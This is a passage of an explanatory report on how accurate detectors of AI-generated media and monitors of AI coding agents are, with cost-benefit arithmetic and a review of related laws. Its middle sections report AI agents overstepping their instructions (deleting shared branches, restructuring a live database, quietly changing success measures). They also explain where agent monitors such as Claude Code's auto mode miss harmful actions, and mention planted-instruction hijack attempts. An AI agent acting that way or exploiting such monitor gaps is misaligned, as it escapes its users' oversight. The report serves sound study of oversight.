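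The researchers found no evidence that international applicants or people who had taken English tests were wrongly flagged more often. This is good evidence that newer detectors have reduced the problem from 2023, although applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate. When the researchers removed leftover headings and essay questions from the files, the verdict changed on 2.7% of essays, mostly from AI to not AI. A university that scans the raw files could therefore accuse applicants because of its own essay questions.

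### Images, speech and video after they have circulated

Detectors of other media do much worse outside the laboratory. Each row of this table compares one detector's results on tests where it did well with its results on material people had shared online. The three rows use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Medium | Measure | Guessing gives | Earlier tests | Circulated material |
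|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Balanced accuracy | 50% | 95% | 61% |
| Speech | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 50% | 0.15% | 49% |
| Video | Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The image figures come from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs correctly passed. The detector in the table had performed best of ten specialised image detectors on earlier tests. On this collection, it wrongly flagged only 1.7% of the photographs but caught only 23% of the AI images.

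General-purpose AI models did better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% with a false positive rate of 1.6%. Part of their advantage comes from general knowledge about the world. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. Some of the images may also have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. The models also rely on clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 12 posts to remove both a sign of AI generation, such as a visible watermark, and the text describing the claim, the models' average detection rate fell by 45 percentage points.

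Small edits are especially hard to catch. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors and models both flagged the edited photograph and passed the original.

*ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven speech detectors on 24,529 clips of public figures, taken from seven social media platforms and covering 14 languages. It compared them by *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it flags. Nine of the detectors had rates below 8% on a standard laboratory test, but all eleven had rates between 40% and 50% on the social media clips. Rates also varied widely by language. One detector had a rate of 1% in Hebrew and 80% in French, though some languages had few clips.

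All eleven detectors were academic, and commercial ones may do better. Re-recording a clip also makes detection hard. In one test that *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites, researchers played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Detectors not trained on such recordings had equal error rates between 38% and 56%.

The video row comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which also tested commercial detectors. The best were right about 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. The audio figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used commercial detectors to help settle some of the labels. But most of the material came from people who already suspected it was fake, so it was probably harder to judge than an ordinary upload. A filter that checked everything would process many more easy cases.

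Detectors fail partly because platforms compress videos when people repost them. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and AI-manipulated videos, using a simulation of the compression that platforms such as WhatsApp and TikTok apply. With false positives held to 1%, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. The one that caught the most had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 before compression, but was barely better than guessing after five rounds of it.

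The detector with the highest area under the curve in the main test, 0.69, caught 1.3% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate, when guessing would catch about 1%. It clearly beat guessing only at high false positive rates. If a law set a minimum area under the curve, a detector could therefore pass and still be useless at any tolerable false positive rate.

Even a carefully measured false positive rate may not hold for other material. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set several video detectors to flag 5% of the real clips in their own test collection. Each detector flagged 15% or more of the real clips in at least one other collection.

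Detectors also go out of date. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X. The detectors caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the authentic ones. One specialised detector caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. False positive rates hardly changed. Some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes, because the researchers used X users' notes and an AI model to label the images, and manual checks agreed with only about 90% of the labels. Labelling mistakes can't explain the decline unless the labels also got much worse over time.

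### A label or an accusation of cheating

Suppose a text detector catches 97% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.7% of human ones, roughly GPTZero's weakest result in Jabarian and Imas's main test. If it checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written, it will correctly flag 970 AI-written essays and wrongly flag 63 human ones.

By the break-even condition, acting on these flags does net good if a false flag does less than about 15 times as much harm as a correct flag does good (970 divided by 63). Whether the harm stays below that limit depends on what happens to the writer. The comparisons in the second column are invented, and one unit is the benefit of one correct flag.

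| What a flag triggers | Harm of a false flag, compared with the benefit of a correct one | Net value | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website adds the label "probably AI-generated" | Equal | +907 | 10.8% |
| A university finds the student guilty of cheating | 50 times as large | −2,180 | 0.2% |

The error rates are the same in both rows. The website could tolerate a detector 15 times worse, while the university would need one more than three times better. Someone who applied Blackstone's ratio, counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a missed one, would narrowly accept the university's policy, with a net value of +340. But a student who honestly writes 20 essays during a degree would have about a 13% chance of at least one false conviction.

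The university could use the same detector more safely by treating a flag as a reason to ask for earlier drafts or talk to the student. That reduces the harm of a false flag but does not change the detector's error rate.

Labels can also do harm. The most cautious of the six image detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tested caught 55% of AI images and flagged 15% of authentic ones. If 1% of the photographs on a platform were AI-generated, this detector would wrongly label 27 authentic photographs for every AI-generated one it caught. Photographers would have good reason to object, and anyone embarrassed by a mislabeled photograph could cite the label as evidence that it was fake. Users would probably learn to ignore the labels, including the correct ones.

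### What four laws require

China, India, the EU and the United States all have rules on AI-generated content, but none specifies an acceptable error rate. The rules assign detection to different companies.

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in the data attached to each file, and in many cases a visible one on the content. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures don't specify how thoroughly a platform must look for such traces. A false positive does fairly little harm,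 because flagged content gets a notice rather than being removed, and the wording is more cautious when the evidence is weaker.

India's amended IT rules, in force since February 2026, come closest to requiring a detector that judges content. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is "synthetically generated" and use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to verify the answer. If the user says yes or the check finds that the upload is synthetic, the platform must label it. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic material through can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post, but it faces no matching penalty for labelling a real video as fake. The same one-sided liability encourages over-removal, and here it applies to a task that many detectors perform poorly. The rules also shortened the deadlines for removing unlawful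 material to three hours after an official order and two hours after a complaint about intimate images, which leaves even less time to check whether something is real.

The EU puts most of the burden on the companies that make AI tools. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, with some extra time for tools already on the market. It requires these companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise it. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. Those that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't require platforms to search for unmarked content.

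The marking must be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which is the closest any of the four laws comes to an accuracy standard. Under drafts of a more detailed, voluntary code of practice, providers would combine an origin record with a watermark, since either can fail alone, and offer a free tool for checking content. The drafts set no maximum rate for misses or false positives. This approach avoids most false accusations because ordinary human work carries no mark. But it misses content made with tools whose makers or users ignore the rules, and people who intend to deceive have the strongest reason to choose such tools.

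The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated, so platforms don't have to detect AI to comply. Since May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Finding those copies calls for matching, the most reliable of the three methods for that task. Most of the risk of error therefore lies in the original request. The act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, lets the Federal Trade Commission penalise one that fails to remove an unlawful image, and gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. If a platform acts on a mistaken or malicious request, its matching software will lead it to remove the known identical copies too.

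## How well do monitors of AI agents work?

A monitor of an AI agent can stop a harmful action before it happens, and a mistake may cause no more than a few seconds' delay. The best-documented monitor, part of the AI company Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250. Its miss rate is much less certain. Anthropic measured 17% on a small set of real cases, while outside researchers measured 81% on tasks with ambiguous instructions.

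### What the monitor checks

Claude Code writes software, runs commands and changes files on a user's computer. By default it used to ask users to approve these steps, and they did so 93% of the time. Anthropic worried that many had stopped paying attention. In March 2026 the company described an alternative called *auto mode*, in which a monitor approves or refuses the steps instead.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode mainly targets agents that go too far while trying to help. In one internal incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database.

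Auto mode lets low-risk actions, such as searching files, go ahead unchecked. For the rest, the monitor, itself a language model, receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might sway the monitor, and the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the monitor got worse at recognising overreach. But without them, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a particular job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

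The monitor then makes one or two checks. In the quick check, a model gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model does a careful check of the same material, reasoning through it before deciding. Auto mode blocks an action only if both checks flag it. The careful check can therefore cancel a flag but never add one, so it lowers the detection rate along with the false positive rate.

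When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

### An extra catch for nearly 800 false blocks

Anthropic published error rates for the quick check alone and for both checks together.

| | Harmless actions wrongly flagged (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
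|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check cancels about 95% of the false flags, but also 11% of the correct flags on real overreach. That is a very good trade-off for most purposes, but the miss rates come from few cases. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases are typical, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval).

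The dangerous actions may not be typical, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The false positive rate, between 0.3% and 0.5%, is much more certain, though all 10,000 actions came from Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic doesn't report what share of actions are dangerous, so suppose it is one in 1,000. Out of 10,000 actions, ten would then be dangerous and 9,990 harmless.

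| | Dangerous actions caught | False blocks | Precision | False blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 5 |
| Quick check alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% | 91 |
| Added by dropping the careful check | 1.0 | 809 | 0.1% | nearly 800 |

Dropping the careful check is worthwhile only if catching one more dangerous action is worth nearly 800 false blocks. If each false block delays the agent by half a minute, that adds up to about six and a half hours, which the owner of a live database might accept. But the total burden would be greater, because at a false positive rate of 8.5%, a harmless agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to step in.

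A law requiring monitors to catch 90% of dangerous actions would be the same mistake as one requiring polygraphs to catch 80% of spies. It would rule out the setting Anthropic uses and allow the one with 21 times as many false blocks.

The number of false blocks per catch depends more on how rare dangerous actions are than on the uncertain miss rate. If the true miss rate is 30% instead of 17%, the number rises only from about five to six. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous instead of one in 1,000, it rises from about five to about 480.

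### False blocks in long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.4% per action and its errors are independent, it would wrongly block at least one action in 55% of harmless 200-action tasks (1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup>).

Auto mode's false blocks are tolerable because they cause, on average, less than one retry per task. Anthropic says that a false block rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false block ended the session. Mistakes do little harm because of how auto mode responds to a flag, not because the monitor is accurate, so a company that used the same monitor to shut agents down could not expect the same result.

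Another approach is to limit the false positive rate for the whole task instead of each step. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a monitor that scores a language model's output as it appears and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. They used outputs already known to be safe or unsafe to choose the threshold, so that at most a given share of the safe ones would ever set off an alarm. The method largely kept false alarms within the chosen limit.

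But it can't make a weak detector catch more. The detector caught nearly 100% of harmful text similar to its training data, but less than 80% in conversations it had not been trained for. The guarantee on false alarms also holds only if future outputs resemble those used to set the threshold. The tests covered maths answers and conversations, not agents, but they suggest how hard a per-task limit would be to meet. To keep the chance of any false block across 200 independent actions to 5%, a monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.026% per action, roughly a sixteenth of auto mode's.

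### Better results in August

Auto mode became the default for most of Claude Code's paying subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, in an experiment on human approvers. Anthropic describes these commands as clearly dangerous, so they were probably easier to recognise than real overreach. The 11% miss rate is within the 9% to 30% range from March, so it doesn't prove that the monitor had improved.

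Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides better evidence of improvement. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new monitor caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

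Anthropic didn't publish a new false positive rate with these results, so part of the gain could come from a stricter monitor that also blocks more harmless actions. The main change was to give the monitor more information, such as whether a project is public or private, which can reduce both false positives and missed harmful actions. But without the new false positive rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from better information and how much from strictness.

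The closest substitute comes from the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include at least one block, whether correct or false. Even if every block were false, a false positive rate of 0.4% with independent errors would reach 10% in sessions of only 26 checked actions. Either Gusto's sessions are short, or the errors cluster in a few of them, or the false positive rate there is lower than 0.4%.

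A test by the company Trajectory Labs is weaker evidence that monitors work, because the monitor had almost nothing to prevent. None of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those where users approved actions themselves. Users may choose different modes for different work, which could explain some of the gap.

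### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on much harder tasks. They wrote 128 requests for work on computer infrastructure, such as clearing out old files. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which items it covered, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the monitor's verdict on each with the correct one.

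Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far (confidence interval about 74% to 87%), partly because 37% of all the actions belonged to categories it treats as routine and doesn't check. But the monitor also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing on these tasks.

The table compares this result with Anthropic's. The false positive rate in the first two rows comes from the same 10,000 harmless actions.

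| Dangerous cases | Source | Missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 invented data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Anthropic | 11% | not published |
| Apollo's attacks, after improvements | Anthropic | 7% | not published |
| Ambiguous tasks, checked actions only | Ji and colleagues | 70% | 32% |

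Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work they tested, and don't think their results contradict Anthropic's. The arithmetic supports this. If only one harmless action in 100 were as ambiguous as the ones they tested, and the monitor wrongly blocked 32% of those, these errors alone would produce an overall false positive rate of about 0.3%. So even with an average rate of 0.4%, a small group of users, perhaps those who maintain servers, could run into false blocks often.

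The overall miss rate depends on the mix of cases in the same way. If auto mode misses 11% of clearly dangerous actions and 81% of ambiguous ones, it misses 18% overall when one dangerous action in ten is ambiguous, and 46% when half are. A company that chose its own test cases could report either figure without changing the monitor, much like the company in deVadoss's model that overstates its share of easy cases.

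Ambiguous requests are hard for auto mode because the monitor has to judge permission as well as danger. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions, but the drawbacks of each version it tried outweighed the benefits.

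Some of these cases may have no clearly correct answer. If a user asks an agent to delete "old" files without saying how old, reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular deletion went too far.

### When the command doesn't reveal the harm

A monitor can also fail because the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command meant to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. It deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because the projects have different settings.

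They built 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, in which one version did damage and the other was harmless. Monitors that judged only the text tended to block both versions or neither. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent had no monitor. (The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the monitor, so Anthropic's own might do better or worse.)

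Wu and colleagues' own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. A monitor then reads that record and decides whether to keep or discard the result.

| Monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless versions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also reads what the command changed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

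Both monitors in the last two rows use the same model. Better information improves a monitor's ROC curve, while a stricter threshold only moves it along the same curve. The extra information raised the cost per task only slightly, from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The main limitation is that discarding the copy can't undo effects outside it, such as a message already sent, so the researchers had to cut off the copy's network access. They also didn't test the system against an attacker who adapts to it.

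Their other test used 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers. Harm occurred in 19.7% of them without a monitor, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with the new system. Auto mode prevented about a quarter of the harm, but the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57% to 44% with auto mode. Some of that fall may be due to running the agent inside Claude Code instead of the researchers' own software.

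Even without a monitor, the agent declined or paused 9% of those tasks before doing harm, so these should not count as a monitor's successes. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared chatbots' own refusals with monitors that read a model's internal activity. The better kind of monitor caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false positive rate. Part of that gain came from refusals that the automatic count had missed, and these monitors mostly tracked the model's own decision to refuse. Such monitors add least when the model would comply with a harmful request, which is when people most need them.

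### Decisions that users would want to know about

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can find decisions that a user should hear about even if they aren't dangerous. For example, an agent might quietly change how it measures success, or delete data that the user wanted to keep.

They used three sets of software projects, each with 50 cases that deserved a warning and 50 that didn't. In the first, the code followed rules that the written requirements left out. In the second, the researchers had changed the code so that it contradicted the requirements but still passed its tests. The third was made up of real sessions with coding agents in which the user later objected to something the agent did.

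Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. "Organised" means software first grouped related evidence for the monitor.

| Monitor | Material | Missing rules | Changed code | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 64% / 28% | 84% / 52% | 90% / 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 76% / 22% | 86% / 38% | 50% / 40% |
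| Kimi K3 | Organised | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 70% / 24% | 72% / 24% | 46% / 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

On the real sessions, Luna flagged 90% of those that needed a warning but also 88% of those that didn't, which makes its detection rate nearly worthless. GLM-5.3 caught far fewer of the sessions that needed a warning but was much more selective, at least with organised material. Each percentage is based on only 50 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

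If one session in 20 contained a decision worth reporting, then across 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 with organised material would raise 27 correct warnings and 152 false ones, and Luna would raise 47 correct and 798 false. Luna would catch 20 more of these decisions, but with about 32 more false warnings for each. It would flag about 85% of sessions, and a user would soon stop reading the warnings.

Monitors also do worse on longer records. Sun and colleagues tested three models as monitors on the raw records of real sessions. On average, the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Organising the evidence recovered some of the loss. This is worrying for laws that rely on monitoring, since people are least able to follow the longest tasks themselves.

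### Which laws require monitors or police reports?

Anthropic introduced auto mode to spare its users interruptions, not to meet a legal duty. Such a duty could arise in the United States if Congress passed the Stop Rogue AI Act or the bill on liability for hacking by agents.

Canada is considering rules for chatbots. Its Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT several times in June 2025, months before the attack, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police.

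The Canadian government then asked a panel of experts whether chatbot companies should have to report imminent threats of violence (The Logic). Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist, said a law was possible but reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

The bill does not appear to create a duty to report. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* lists three duties for chatbot services: to reduce the risk of harmful content, to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and to take emergency measures in a crisis. Companies would also have to describe any procedure they have for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*.

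Section 51 comes closer to requiring a detector. It would make chatbot services refer users who express an intention to harm themselves or others to an appropriate crisis service, and a company with millions of users can do that only if software recognises such conversations. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill doesn't define an appropriate service, which could include the police.

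The bill may still change. It was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026, and *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) predicted revisions. It also leaves many issues to later regulations, as the law professor Michael Geist pointed out in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

### When a flag costs more than a retry

A monitor's error rates can be low enough for a flag to trigger a retry but too high for it to trigger a police report. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 actions, in which auto mode's two checks together catch 8.3 dangerous actions and wrongly flag 40 harmless ones. It assumes that each catch prevents $500 of damage. That figure and the costs of a false flag are invented.

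| What a flag triggers | Cost of a false flag | Net value | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries another way | $0.10 | +$4,100 | any |
| The company suspends the user's account | $200 | −$3,800 | 0.2% |
| The company reports the user to the police | $5,000 | −$196,000 | 0.008% |

The benefit is the same in every row because blocking the action already prevents the damage. When an agent oversteps by mistake, suspending or reporting its user adds no benefit. If a user is causing harm deliberately, suspending them might prevent further attempts, which would make each catch worth more. By the break-even formula, a catch would have to be worth about $960 to justify suspensions and $24,000 to justify police reports.

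A harsh response to a flag is even less reasonable when tasks are long. If one flag were enough to suspend an account, 55% of innocent tasks with 200 checked actions would end in a suspension. Waiting for several flags would help, but less than it would if errors were independent, because an agent that is wrongly blocked often tries something similar next.

The base rate is probably much lower for a chatbot company looking for violent users. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users are planning an attack, and its detector checks each user once with auto mode's error rates. It finds 83 of the 100 and wrongly flags 400,000 other people. The harm seems small if a flag makes the chatbot suggest a crisis line, since those people see a phone number they don't need. But if every flag goes to the police, they receive about 4,800 mistaken reports for each correct one.

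To bring that down to 100 mistaken reports for each correct one, the company could mistakenly report only about one in 12,000 innocent users. If the police could then prevent only one in ten of the attacks they heard about, there would still be 1,000 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Some people would accept that to stop a mass shooting, but they would also have to consider what else the police could have done with the time.

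The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show how readily companies should report users to the police. OpenAI's detector flagged the right person, and the company decided that a ban was enough. But we can't infer from one correct flag how many harmless users the same systems flagged, so we don't know how many mistaken reports a lower threshold for reporting would have produced. Canada's disclosure rule would show how often companies contact the police. To calculate the precision of those reports, the regulator would also need to know how many concerned a real threat.

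## Can human review and appeals make up for a weak filter?

Human review and appeals correct some of a weak filter's errors. Defenders of imperfect filters often argue that a reviewer looks at each flag before anything serious happens, and that anyone wrongly flagged can appeal. But reviewers run short of time and attention when most flags are false, many people never appeal, and some harm is permanent by the time an appeal succeeds.

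### A second check on the billion messages

The detector in the billion-message example raises 900 correct flags and 999,999 false ones. Suppose a reviewer reads every flagged message, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to 7.9%, but the confirmed flags still include about 12 harmless messages for every harmful one.

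The 1% figure holds only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is unlikely. The detector flagged these harmless messages because they resemble harmful ones, and a person may misjudge them for the same reason. A detector can also learn reviewers' mistakes if a company trains it on their past decisions. So a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of harmless messages in general might wrongly confirm 20% of those the detector flags.

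| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 999,999 | 0.09% |
| Reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's | 855 | 10,000 | 7.9% |
| Reviewer's errors overlap with the detector's | 855 | 200,000 | 0.4% |

Human review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 95 (95% divided by 1%) if the reviewers' errors are independent of the filter's, but by less than five if the errors overlap. A company that tests its reviewers on ordinary messages will overestimate how much they help, because the messages they review at work are more confusing.

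Reviewers add most when they have evidence that the detector lacked. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, describes a case where such evidence was missing. Criminals hijacked accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post child sexual abuse material. Automated detection flagged the posts, and the account holders were referred to specialised prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. In 2024 the prosecutors declined to open about 2,300 investigations because they concluded that the account holders had done nothing wrong.

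The detectors had classified the images correctly, so a better image detector would have flagged the same posts, and a reviewer who looked only at the images would have confirmed every one. Evidence about the account, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, could have cleared the account holders.

### More reports, fewer cases reached

Suppose a police unit can read 800 reports a day. A platform sends it 700 a day, so the unit reads them all the same day and finds the 70 that are true cases. Then a new law makes the platform lower its threshold.

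| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received per day | 700 | 1,000 |
| True cases among them | 70 | 80 |
| Reports read per day | 700 | 800 |
| True cases read per day | 70 | 64 |
| Reports waiting after 30 days | 0 | 6,000 |
| Wait for a new report by then | none | 7.5 days |

The detector now finds ten more true cases a day, but the police reach six fewer, because false reports take up their time. After a month, 480 true cases are waiting. After a year, a new report would wait three months.

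The unit could read the highest-scoring reports first. If the original 700 all score above the new ones, it would reach about 73 true cases a day, three more than before the law. The other seven true cases would remain unread, perhaps forever. Once reviewers are at capacity, lowering the threshold brings almost no benefit, even if the detection rate looks good.

North Rhine-Westphalia's prosecutors are already at capacity. According to Wilde, 13 prosecutors handle abuse-material cases. In 2025 they completed roughly 11,600 investigations of identified suspects and 3,200 of unidentified ones, which is about 1,140 each, or five every working day. At that pace, 2,300 referrals would occupy two of the 13 for a year. Dropping a case after reading it presumably takes less time than completing an investigation, so the real burden was probably smaller. A general duty to scan, which EU lawmakers have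 been debating, would add to their workload.

German figures suggest that nearly half of such referrals are unusable. The federal police, the BKA, receive referrals from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house to which the big platforms report. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025) records 205,728 of these referrals in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law.

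The other 48% were not all detector errors, because a platform may correctly report something that is not a crime in Germany. A referral can also be "relevant" even if it leads the police to the wrong person. The referrals about hijacked accounts would probably count as relevant, since the images were illegal.

Even a relevant referral can fail to identify a suspect. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch says 75% of leads identify one. He expects this to rise to 95% if internet providers have to keep records of their customers' IP addresses for three months. The obstacle in those additional cases is missing records, which neither a better detector nor more reviewers would supply.

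Police already sort reports by urgency. In Lower Saxony, just under 15% of NCMEC cases in 2025 arrived from the BKA marked as priorities, according to the Lower Saxony Interior Ministry's *Cybercrime und Kinderpornografie in Niedersachsen 2025*. The criteria include whether suspects film themselves or others and whether they have relevant police records. This gets urgent cases read sooner, but an abuser with no record whose report contains only a known image could easily end up in the ordinary queue.

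### One dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones

Having enough reviewers doesn't help if they stop paying attention. Anthropic tested reviewers' attention before it made auto mode, the monitor in its coding agent, the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were in a coding study. As they worked, the agent asked them to approve its commands one by one. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

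The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% when the command came early in the session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the tool that won this comparison, and the study supported a decision the company wanted to make. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command destroyed something. An engineer with a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

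Fatigue may not explain the entire fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point, so the testers who had answered more than 50 requests by then may have been the hastier ones. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands.

Behaviour outside the study suggests the same thing, though. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, and they start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figures don't show how many dangerous ones get through. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so people evidently do read requests when they are rare and worth answering.

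The study also shows that a person may add little to a detector. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16. Blocking every command that either the tester or auto mode objected to would have raised the detection rate from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers were approving unfiltered commands, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers who read flagged items usually see a higher share of true cases, which may keep them more alert. But when the filter is weak and the harm is rare, nearly all the flagged items are harmless too, as in the billion-message example, where only one flag in 1,112 is correct.

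A bored reviewer's mistakes depend on which answer has become automatic. Reviewers who dismiss flags by habit will reject correct ones. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would confirm only about 122 of the 900 harmful messages that the detector caught. If they instead agree with the software by habit, they will uphold its false flags, and the review becomes a formality. A company can check for either habit by planting known cases among the flags, much as the vendor did.

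### The right to complain

Appeals can help only if people file them. The uploader of a video is the one person with a strong reason to examine the decision carefully, and can also provide new evidence, since they usually know where the video came from.

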